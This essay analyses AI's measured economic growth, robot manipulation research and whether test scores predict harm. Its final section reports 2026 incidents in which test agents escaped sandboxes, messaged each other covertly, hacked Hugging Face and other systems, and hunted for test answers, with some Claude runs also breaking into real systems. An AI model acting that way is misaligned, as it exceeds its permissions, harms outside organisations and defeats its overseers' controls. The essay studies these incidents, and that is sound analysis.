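Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in Import AI that most economic data look ordinary, but that everyone working in AI, including him, finds it impossible to reconcile the technology with an economy that stays normal. The data could be wrong, since GDP leaves some things out and measures some of AI's benefits poorly.

But the omission would have to be very large. If a $30 trillion economy grew by 40 percent while statisticians recorded 2 percent, they would be missing $11.4 trillion of output in the first year and about $28 trillion in the second. If they instead recorded spending correctly but got prices wrong, a 5 percent rise in total spending and a 40 percent rise in real output would mean that prices had fallen by a quarter. The official price index for American consumer spending rose by 3.8 percent in the year to October 2026.

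GDP leaves out the value people get from free chatbots, among other things. A 2025 survey cited by Carollo and colleagues found that about half of American adults, or roughly 135 million people, used AI outside work. If each of them would have paid $100 a month for something they got free, the missing value would be about $160 billion a year, or half a percent of GDP. For free benefits to hide 40 percent growth, they would have to be worth an average of $84,000 per user in the first year and over $200,000 in the second, while the median American household earns less than $100,000. Like data centre spending, the missing value also adds to growth only while it is increasing.

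Korinek and McKelvey (2026) raise a more serious challenge in *Measuring the AI economy*. They argue that conventional statistics hide most of the growth in AI itself, because AI keeps getting better and cheaper. A chatbot that costs $20 a month may improve greatly during the year, but if the price index treats it as the same product, measured real output doesn't rise. They adjust for this by tracking what software developers pay for AI of a fixed level of performance and by estimating how fast algorithms improve.

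Korinek and McKelvey report in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* that American spending on AI computing grew by over 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, and computing capacity by over 200 percent. After adjusting for quality, AI output grew by over 2,000 percent a year, and better algorithms made the largest difference. At these rates, spending becomes 2.4 times as large each year and output 21 times as large, so the price of a given amount of AI falls by about 89 percent.

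Conversable Economist, in *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?*, puts their estimate of current spending on AI computing at roughly $250 billion a year. At 140 percent growth, it would have been about $104 billion a year earlier. Now take an economy of $30 trillion in which everything else grows by 2 percent and other prices don't change. If statisticians assume that AI's price hasn't changed, they record total growth of 2.5 percent. If they accept the 21-fold rise in AI output, the answer depends on which year's prices they use:

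| How statisticians value AI output | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|
| No adjustment for better quality | 2.5% |
| At this year's prices | 2.8% |
| At last year's prices | 8.9% |
| Geometric average of the last two | 5.8% |

This year's AI output would be worth about $2.2 trillion at last year's prices, while last year's output would be worth only $12 billion at this year's prices. American statisticians normally average the two methods, which makes little difference when prices change by a few percent but a large one when they fall by 89 percent. On this calculation, the official figures could be missing more than 3 percentage points of growth. That is more than the economy grew in 2025, so Korinek and McKelvey are right that the issue deserves attention. They propose publishing separate accounts for AI alongside GDP.

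The 5.8 percent is probably much too high, though. It treats all AI computing as a finished product, but firms use a lot of it to make other things. It also values some of the extra AI at last year's prices, and nobody would have paid those prices for 21 times as much AI. Korinek and McKelvey's figures also imply a sevenfold efficiency gain on top of the growth in computing capacity, while Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms make models about three times as efficient each year. With a threefold gain, the average in the table falls from 5.8 to 3.7 percent.

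For the same formula to give 40 percent, spending on AI computing would have to start at about $1.1 trillion, eleven times the amount in the example. If spending and prices kept changing at their recent rates, that could happen within about three years. But a company that uses 21 times as much AI to answer customers' questions doesn't help them 21 times as much, so even then the index could grow far faster than people's living standards.

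Statistics can also miss output growth at the firms that use AI. Statisticians often estimate the real output of services by dividing revenue by a price index, as Soto and colleagues point out. If a law firm drafts twice as many contracts and charges half as much for each, its output doubles but its revenue stays the same. If the index misses the price cut, measured output stays the same too. This could hide more growth than mismeasuring the quality of AI itself, because services are such a large part of the economy. Suppose all the hidden growth were in the industries most exposed to AI, and they produced a quarter of GDP. For the whole economy to grow by 40 percent while the rest grew by 2 percent, their real output would have to rise by about 150 percent a year. If their revenue grew at an ordinary 5 percent, their prices would have to fall by almost 60 percent a year. A $1,000 legal bill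 would drop to about $410 after one year and $170 after two, which clients would notice even if the price index missed it.

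## Whether reasoning ability carries over to robots

Some robots can already dribble a basketball. Tangermann's *This Video of a Robot Playing Basketball Is EXTREMELY Impressive* describes footage from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in which a Unitree G1, a Chinese-made humanoid robot, dribbles, takes jump shots and pivots on one foot to get past a student trying to block it. But the G1 didn't learn this from anything an exam tests, and the software that moves it couldn't answer an exam question. It is less clear whether the models that pass exams are getting better at physical work as a result.

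### What dribbling demands

A basketball that leaves the floor at 4 metres per second takes about 0.4 seconds to rise 80 centimetres. The ball loses energy with each bounce, so the player has to push it back down at the right moment and angle. A slightly wrong push sends the next bounce off to one side, and unless the player corrects it, the ball is out of reach a few bounces later. A humanoid robot has to do this while walking and keeping its balance.

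According to Digitec's *Throwing, catching, hitting*, a baseball robot called AthenaZero hit 27 of 33 tennis balls arriving at about 48 kilometres an hour, and swinging two milliseconds too early or late could mean a miss. A ball at that speed travels less than 3 centimetres in two milliseconds. AthenaZero had an easier job than a basketball player because it stands in a fixed place, so it doesn't have to balance, and infrared cameras around it tracked the ball.

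The G1 learned by imitation, using a method called SkillMimic. According to Notebookcheck, researchers first record human players with video and motion-tracking suits. A virtual copy of the robot then practises the movements in a simulator, and the researchers transfer the result to the real machine. Practice in simulation costs little and can't damage the robot. In 2018, the computer scientists Libin Liu and Jessica Hodgins trained a simulated player to dribble. The transfer to a real robot was harder because real balls and floors never behave quite like simulated ones. Pandaily's *Unitree G1 Nails a Perfect Layup* (2025) reported a smooth three-step layup by the real robot that November.

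A video can show that a robot succeeded at least once, but not how often it fails. The student did block one of the G1's shots. The Russian sports site Чемпионат reports that Toyota's 218-centimetre basketball robot can move around the court, dribble and shoot free throws. At half-time of a Japanese league game, it made a free throw and missed a three-pointer, according to İdman.Biz's *Toyota представила робота-баскетболиста на матче в Японии*. Success rates are better documented in football. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Roboter trifft gegen Menschentorwart* describes a Chinese humanoid that scored with 80 to 90 percent of its shots from the front part of the pitch and sometimes beat a human goalkeeper.

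Engineers trained each of these robots for its sport, and nothing in the G1's basketball training would help it fold a towel. A general system would learn a new skill from an instruction, a few examples or some practice. AthenaZero is a small step towards this because it can learn a basic juggling pattern in under ten minutes of practice, but people still choose the skill and set up the training.

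### Moravec's paradox and the shortage of movement data

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are very refined and people use them without noticing. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it feels hard because people aren't very good at it.

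A second reason is that language models have far more training data than robot models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model from 2024, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 740 million hours to read. The same year, the American robotics company Physical Intelligence trained its first general robot model on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Another company, Generalist, said in November 2025 that it had collected 270,000 hours. Reading DeepSeek-V3's training text would still take almost 3,000 times as long.

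Text also leaves out most of what a robot needs. A recipe includes the step of cracking an egg, but not how much force to use or how the fingers should react when the shell gives way. Videos show where the hand goes but not how hard it presses. Companies usually record this missing information by having people steer robots by remote control, so an hour of data takes an hour of someone's time.

### How a vision-language-action model works

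A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Most of these models consist of a vision-language model, which has learned from text and pictures on the internet, and a smaller action model that has learned from robots. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, built a typical one, which works in four steps:

1. The vision-language model receives the camera images and an instruction such as "plug in the charger". It turns them into long lists of numbers that represent what is in the scene and what the person wants.
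2. The action model receives those numbers together with the current positions of the robot's joints.
3. It starts from random movements and refines them in four passes into a short sequence of commands, for example the next 16.
4. The robot carries out some of the commands, the cameras take new pictures, and the process starts again.

The third step relies on a method called flow matching. During training, the software mixes a movement *A* that a person demonstrated with random noise *ε*:

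mixture = (1 − *τ*) × *ε* + *τ* × *A*

*τ* runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the demonstrated movement). The action model receives the mixture and must predict *A* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the demonstrated movement. If the demonstrator turned a joint to 30 degrees and the noise is 10, the mixture at *τ* = 0.25 is 15 and the correct prediction is 20. After training on many such examples, the model can start from pure noise and produce a sensible movement.

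The vision-language model contributes what it learned before any robot training, such as what a charger looks like and that it goes into a socket. It can also split "tidy the kitchen" into smaller tasks. The robot has to learn the rest from demonstrations, including how its particular arm moves and what to do when the plug catches on the edge of the socket.

Slow computation is a problem for robots playing sports. ScaleVLA needs about 216 milliseconds to produce each sequence. In that time, a ball leaving the floor at 4 metres per second rises more than 60 centimetres. Some robots therefore pair a slow model that interprets the scene with a fast one that controls the body. In Helix, the robot maker Figure's version of this system, the fast model issues commands 200 times a second.

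### Letting a language model move the arms itself

The most direct way to test whether reasoning carries over is to leave out any component trained on robot data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, gave language models control of two simulated robot arms. At each turn, the model gets pictures from three cameras and the positions of both grippers, and it replies with a target position. Ordinary geometry software calculates the joint angles, and the simulator returns new pictures and how far the gripper missed the target. They used RoboDojo, a set of 42 tabletop tasks in five categories, and ran each task 50 times.

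One of the models was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had a nearly perfect score on the hardest FrontierMath problems. The table compares its success rates with those of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and with those of DM0.5, the best of 40 systems trained on robot data.

| RoboDojo category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting to changed conditions | 30.5% | 11.0% | 0% |
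| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 1.7% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 0% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 0.9% |

Astra had no special robot training for the test and still had the highest average, which is strong evidence that some general ability carries over. It did best when the hard part was understanding the request. When the task was to solve an equation with objects on the table, Astra succeeded 40 percent of the time and the robot-trained systems never did. Astra never inserted tubes into a rack, which the best robot-trained system did 59 percent of the time. In a task based on the tile game mahjong, Astra could pick out the correct tile but never completed the task, while the best robot-trained system succeeded 90 percent of the time.

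The comparison favours Astra somewhat. It received a written description of each task and its scoring rules, which the other systems did not. Its thinking also takes up no time in the simulator, where only movement counts against the step limit. In the real world, a bouncing ball would keep moving while Astra thought. Even with these advantages, Astra had trouble grasping objects from a moving conveyor.

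Results on real robots are mixed. Zhang and colleagues stopped their trials because Astra repeatedly made unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes Astra using real robot arms to fold a T-shirt into a square, stack towel rolls into a pyramid and put flowers in a vase. The paper reports only one or two runs per task, too few to estimate Astra's reliability on any of them.

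Astra does better when combined with a robot-trained model. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robot company Galbot paired it with a model from Physical Intelligence, and the combination succeeded in 48 percent of attempts on some of the RoboDojo tasks. But moving a few objects across a table was expensive with or without the second model. Fifty attempts took 625 million tokens with it and 1.13 billion without it. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, each attempt would cost about $12.50 with the second model and $23 without it.

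### Which test scores go with success on robots

In *Where is Physical RSI capability from?*, another Galbot team, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), looked for exam-like tests that predict this ability. They gave six language models 18 of the RoboDojo tasks and let them retry up to 17 times while keeping notes and code from earlier attempts. Astra solved 15 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 13. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only one, although it had scored higher than Astra on a public coding test.

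Li and colleagues compared the results with scores from 17 public tests, which they sorted into four groups. The models ranked in nearly the same order on spatial reasoning tests as on their first attempts (a rank correlation of 0.94). Visual perception tests matched the final scores equally well. Coding tests had little relation to either, with no correlation above 0.37.

With only six models and 20 correlations, a close match could easily be due to chance. The pattern is still plausible, and it suggests that an exam in physics or law is a poor guide to how well a model will control a robot. A model whose vision improves along with its reasoning will get better at both exams and robot control, which can make the exams look more relevant than they are.

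The notes the models kept mattered a lot. In a separate test on six tasks, Astra succeeded in 42 percent of later rounds with its history and 8 percent without it, so it was learning from failure and not just getting lucky after many tries. But what it learned was partly specific to the arrangement of objects it had practised with. It succeeded 14 times out of 16 in that arrangement and 27 times out of 60 in new ones.

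### Swapping in a stronger model

Yu and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment, changing only the vision-language model and keeping the robot, its training data and the action model the same. The vision-language models ranged from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers tested most of them in simulation and three on a real two-armed robot, which had to pick up a phone charger, pass it from one hand to the other and plug it in.

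| Vision-language model | Altered scenes (simulated) | New kitchens (simulated) | Real charger, usual position | Real charger, new position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2, 2 billion | 23% | 43% | 4 of 10 | 5 of 15 |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 8 billion | 31% | 46% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 23% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 552 billion | 45% | 55% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 15 |
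| Physical Intelligence's π0.5, trained on robots | not tested | not tested | 8 of 10 | 7 of 15 |

The largest model did best and needed fewer demonstrations. On one set of simulated tasks it succeeded 88 percent of the time after 10 demonstrations per task, while the smallest model reached 86 percent after 50. Since demonstrations are expensive, needing fewer of them could be the main benefit of using a strong vision-language model in robotics.

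The rest of the table gives less support to the idea that reasoning is what matters. Increasing model size from 2 to 32 billion parameters made no consistent difference on either simulated test. The gain came with DeepSeek's model, which differs from the others in design as well as size and received more than twice as much input per observation. With ten trials each, chance would produce a gap as large as nine successes against four about 6 percent of the time. π0.5, a much smaller model trained on robot data, had only one fewer success than DeepSeek's model in each position.

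In earlier experiments with smaller models, reported in *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned nine vision-language models into robot controllers in the same way and tested them in three simulators. Starting from a trained model worked better than starting from scratch, but a model's scores on ordinary tests poorly predicted how well it would control a robot. Kosmos-2, an older model, beat newer ones in some settings. Extra training in answering questions about physical scenes or judging depth didn't reliably help. The researchers traced the main weakness to the part of the models that processes images, not the part that handles language.

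*GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) compared three vision-language models on real robots and found that Google's Gemma 4 did well on structured tasks, but only the older PaliGemma2 ever folded a shirt. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) kept a model's design unchanged and gave it further training aimed at physical tasks, which raised success rates by 7.6 to 21.4 percentage points. The choice of vision-language model therefore matters a good deal. Knowledge of space and movement seems to help most, and a model can get much better at exams without gaining much of that knowledge.

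### Unfamiliar rooms and moved cameras

Robot models often perform much better in the setting where they trained than in a slightly different one. Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, succeeds about 94 percent of the time on LIBERO, a common set of simulated tabletop tasks. According to *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026), its success rate falls to 13.8 percent if somebody moves the camera and to 6 percent if the arm starts in a different position. A person who had learned to put a bowl on a plate would hardly notice either change. Newer models handle such changes better, and the one in *Beyond Data Scaling* averages 82.6 percent across all the changes in this test.

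Physical Intelligence built π0.5 to work in unfamiliar homes. The company collected about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in roughly a hundred homes. In April 2025 it showed a robot running π0.5 tidying kitchens and bedrooms in new homes, though it acknowledged that the robot didn't always succeed. In November 2025 it said a later model had folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for two hours without interruption. Google said in March 2025 that its Gemini Robotics model did more than twice as well as the best rivals on tests with new objects, instructions and surroundings.

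These are companies' reports about their own products. On RoboDojo, π0.5 succeeded in only 6.9 percent of attempts. RoboDojo includes tasks much harder than picking up clothes, so the low score doesn't contradict the companies' results, but it suggests that their videos make the robots look more capable than they are. Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) calls doing the laundry the real test for humanoids, which seems right, since the clothes are arranged differently every time.

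### Factories and driverless taxis

Factories avoid much of this difficulty because engineers can keep everything in the same place. Figure said in November 2025 that its humanoids had spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where they ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding, or about 72 an hour. A full-time employee works that many hours in under eight months, so this was more a long trial than a replacement for a workforce. Figure described zero human interventions per shift as a target and said the forearm had been the part most likely to fail.

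Driverless taxis are the most mature case of a robot working among the public. In 2009 Google started the self-driving project that became Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. By February 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week. Its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, and by its own analysis they had 91 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same roads. But Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, about 25,000 times that total.

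Waymo still employs people to respond when its cars request help with uncertain situations. When a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for confirmation at once that the staff fell behind, and some cars blocked the road. Most of the time, though, the cars drive without human help, so it is not true in general that machines can't handle the physical world.

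Waymo took eleven years to get from its first project to a public service in one area, even though driving is in some ways an easy physical job. A car only has to steer, accelerate and brake while avoiding contact with other objects, whereas a robot that cooks or repairs pipes has to handle objects constantly. Waymo relied on laser sensors, detailed maps and enormous amounts of driving data, and it opened the service before expert-level language models arrived.

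### How much work is mainly physical

US Bureau of Labor Statistics data on jobs and wages by occupation allow a rough estimate of how much paid work is physical. In the May 2023 survey, about 35 percent of employees worked in food preparation, cleaning, construction, repair, manufacturing, farming, transport or warehousing, and they earned about 25 percent of all wages. Adding health aides and personal care workers, such as hairdressers, brings the total to around 42 percent of jobs and 28 percent of wages.

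The estimate counts whole occupations, so it includes cooks' menu planning but excludes nurses' lifting and injections. It also excludes unpaid housework. Even so, physical work is probably between a quarter and a third of what employers pay for, and it would limit output if everything else became cheap.

If labour earns two thirds of income, 28 percent of wages is about 19 percent of income. The earlier table on whether growth keeps accelerating assumed 25 percent. Using 19 percent lowers θ from 0.35 to 0.29. This is above the return to research of 0.2, so growth would still eventually slow if people did all the physical work.

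### How fast robots could improve

People who expect rapid progress can point to the jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra, which raised success on RoboDojo from under 1 percent to 22 percent. Anyone who concluded from GPT-5.5's score that language models can't control robots would have been wrong almost at once. AI can also help robotics without controlling the robot directly. When Zhang and colleagues asked Astra to play a simulated piano with two robot hands, it wrote a program to move the fingers and improved it by trial and error. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, two teams of employees who weren't robotics experts programmed a robot dog to fetch a ball, and the team with access to Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both teams finished.

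A language model that does well on exams seems most likely to help a robot dribble a basketball by writing the program that trains a small, fast controller to time each bounce. The model then doesn't need to time the bounces itself. Researchers can run thousands of simulated robots at once, and a model that is good at programming could manage those experiments day and night. If that works for dribbling, it could work for many other skills.

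But experiments on physical robots run in real time. If a robot drops a plate, someone has to clean up before the experiment can continue, and a robot that moves unsafely can end the trial, as Astra did. Motors and fingers also wear out. Simulators are worst at modelling cloth, food and friction, which are common in household work. A humanoid heavy enough to lift a patient can also injure one by falling, so regulators and insurers will want a long safety record before they let it work unsupervised.

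Building enough robots would take years, however intelligent AI became. The research firm Omdia estimated that makers shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. Roughly 53 million Americans work in the mainly physical occupations above, not counting care. If production doubled every year and no robots wore out, the total would pass 50 million in 2036, or in 2033 if production tripled every year. The number needed could be much smaller, because a robot that can work nights replaces more than one person and many jobs suit a cheaper machine without legs. But factories would have to start expanding before anyone had shown that a humanoid can do most of those jobs.

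## Whether test scores predict harm

Factories would have to build millions of robots before the robots changed national output, but a single AI system with an internet connection can break into a company, so claims about growth and claims about harm need separate evidence.

The statement that AGI need not cause harm can mean at least three things. The first is that harm isn't part of the definition of AGI, which is true of nearly every definition in use but doesn't help predict what such systems will do. The second is that a very capable system might never hurt anyone. This is also true, because a model that only answers an examiner's questions has no direct means of damaging anything. The third is that a lack of harm so far is only weak evidence of how capable the systems are.

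Cowen's complaint about people who wait for signs of doom relied on something like this last meaning. He had a point, but by the same reasoning a lack of disasters isn't very reassuring either. And since the summer of 2026, it has been clear that AI systems have done some damage.

### Averages and worst cases

Growth depends on how well AI does on average across millions of workplaces, but harm can depend on the best result any one attacker gets. Suppose an AI system completes a complicated job once in a thousand tries. No firm would use it for bookkeeping, because somebody would have to redo the other 999 sets of accounts, so it would add nothing to GDP. But if the tries are independent, an attacker who can make a thousand of them has a 63 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^1000). Three thousand tries raise the chance to 95 percent.

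Repeated attempts help an attacker only if each failure takes little time and material. Software can make thousands of attempts overnight if nobody notices and blocks it. Making a biological weapon takes materials and months of physical work, and a failed attempt can use as much of both as a successful one. Jones argues that an attacker needs to break only one weak link in the target. But the attacker's own project may also be a long chain of steps, as in the O-ring theory, and failure at any step could ruin it, which would help protect the public.

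### A laboratory trial with beginners

By early 2025, AI outscored most biologists on some written tests. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Some people worried that such a model could coach a beginner through dangerous laboratory work, but a written test can't show whether the coaching would work.

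*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had hardly any laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that represented the skills needed to produce a virus, and the judges didn't know who had used AI.

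Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. So few people finished that the comparison can't rule out a large effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

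After seeing these results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have lowered success by a quarter or more than doubled it, though the estimated probability that it helped was about 86 percent. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. A larger share of the AI group completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

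The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The group with AI became somewhat less confident in AI between the second week and the eighth, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Beginners gained much more on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. Beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that experts had tried, and the models alone often did even better. The comparison between 4.16 and 1.4 isn't exact, because the first measures accuracy on problems and the second measures success in a laboratory. But the gap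 fits the evidence from robotics, where a model's performance on written questions was also a poor predictor of its performance at physical work.

The trial is fairly reassuring about what an average beginner could do with a model from mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about the worst case, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it for that. The most dangerous user might have years of training and a newer model, and 77 volunteers probably included nobody like that. But the trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because it supplied the laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to find, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one working project.

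The effect of a given gain in skill is also hard to judge. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold gain from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Suppose the chance of such an outbreak is 0.1 percent a year and AI doubles it. The chance of ten years without one falls only from 99 to 98 percent. Ten years without an outbreak would therefore be almost no evidence about whether AI had doubled the risk, even though an outbreak could kill a great many people.

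### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents were taking a test of how well they could attack software. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model running with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to get online and leave each other messages, and then searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

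Nobody had ordered the attack on Hugging Face. An employee there who helped investigate thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal data and to several credentials, such as passwords and access keys. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and data. It rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement, but did not yet know whose agents were responsible. The agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters before a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate.

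Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one OpenAI team saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in July didn't know how serious these signs were. By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected them. Some of the activity was less serious than a break-in. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes agents leaving notes for one another on public websites, including a schoolteacher's chemistry site. OpenAI told ITPro that it had found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

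California sued OpenAI in November. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* adds that the complaint alleges access to foreign government databases containing health information. No court has yet tested these allegations. The count also shows little about severity, because the industry has no agreed standard for what to report.

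After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude broke into real systems, belonging to three organisations. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's working data. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems before the hosting site's security software removed it.

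Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If exam questions exposed this kind of behaviour at that rate, a 198-question exam like GPQA Diamond would catch it less than 1 percent of the time. But the rate isn't a reliable measure of how dangerous Claude is, since it depends on how often the tests were misconfigured. It was also too low, because the AI Anthropic used to search the records missed a fourth incident from January.

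People had already used AI for deliberate attacks. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Discloses Hacking Incidents Amid Alarm Over OpenAI Autonomous Cyberattacks* cites Anthropic's 2025 reports of criminals who used Claude for large-scale extortion, and of a spying campaign that Anthropic attributed to a group probably backed by the Chinese state. Those attackers chose their targets, and the damage depended on their aims as well as the model's ability.

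### What the agents had that an exam doesn't test

Unlike a model taking an exam, the agents in these tests could run programs, see the results and try again. They could also reach other people's computers because of a fault or a mistake. OpenAI's agents could share discoveries, so a group could continue an attack after one member got stuck. Exam scores might help predict how well an agent uses such opportunities, but they don't show whether it will have them.

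The agents' persistence mattered as much as their knowledge. The test OpenAI's agents were taking had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. The trouble came mostly from tasks the agents couldn't solve, and a model that could solve every task honestly would have had less reason to look for answers elsewhere. A higher score could therefore go with either more harm or less.

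The scores alone would also have made cheating look like skill. Many agents had already found the expected answers by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they believed the marking software would also check how they had got those answers. It didn't, so the break-in gained them no extra marks.

OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that attempts to compromise computer systems could become more than a hundred times rarer. This is OpenAI's most useful evidence because it shows that the risk depended heavily on the settings in which the model ran, which an exam score for the model alone doesn't measure. However, OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, and the result applies only to this one test.

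Agents in the same setting behaved differently. Some of OpenAI's agents read the messages, called the activity unethical and refused to join in. Anthropic's three models also reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 considered that the targets might be real but went back to treating everything as a simulation. A newer research model stopped, but only after it had broken in. Newer models may have better judgment, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three cases that nobody set up as an experiment.

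### The thresholds that developers set

AI companies already judge risk more by the worst case than by the average. OpenAI's 2025 framework for dangerous capabilities defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model counts as "High" if it could make existing routes to such harm much easier, and as "Critical" if it could open new ones. In biology, a model is High if it can give people with only basic training meaningful help that lets them make a known biological or chemical threat. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and requires them during development as well for a Critical model.

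Companies act before they have proof that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against biological misuse because it couldn't rule out that they were needed. A month later, Hong and colleagues gave beginners several models, including Opus 4. Their result doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake, since it is consistent with a gain of up to about 2.6 times and doesn't cover trained users. It makes sense to act on weaker evidence when the risk is mass death than when a company is deciding whether to spend money on AI for its accounts.

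After the July intrusion, OpenAI wrote that Astra and similar models might have Critical cyber capabilities, and on 1 September it announced that Astra had reached that level. The general ability behind Astra's exam scores probably contributed to those capabilities, so a jump in exam results is a good reason to check a model for dangerous abilities. The check has to involve tools and realistic targets, which can make it dangerous too, as the events of July showed.

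### From break-ins to larger harms

The known damage from these tests is mainly copied data, stolen credentials, altered websites and cleanup costs. California's lawsuit raises the possibility of attacks on power grids and hospitals. Such attacks would take further steps, and the break-in at Hugging Face didn't test whether the agents could carry them out. An AI's ability to break into computers also doesn't show that it could help someone through months of laboratory work.

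An investigator of the attack called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and thought it might be the last such warning. That is a personal judgment, and the incident gives no way to estimate how likely a much worse attack is. It does show that current systems can carry out a real, multi-stage attack that nobody ordered, which a sceptic could reasonably have called speculation before July.

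There have probably been more incidents than are known. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson) quotes Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, as saying that Anthropic found the break-ins only because it started looking. Statistical agencies measure output every quarter whether or not anyone suspects a change, but nobody routinely measures break-ins by AI. A lack of reported attacks is therefore weaker evidence against harm than ordinary GDP figures are against rapid growth.

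Future damage will also depend on the defenders. Hugging Face used AI to detect the attack and analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. OpenAI expects downloadable models to match the abilities of its July agents soon. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction in attacks came from instructions and software that it controls, and an attacker running a downloaded model can leave them out.

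## Forecasts, wagers and the observations that would decide them

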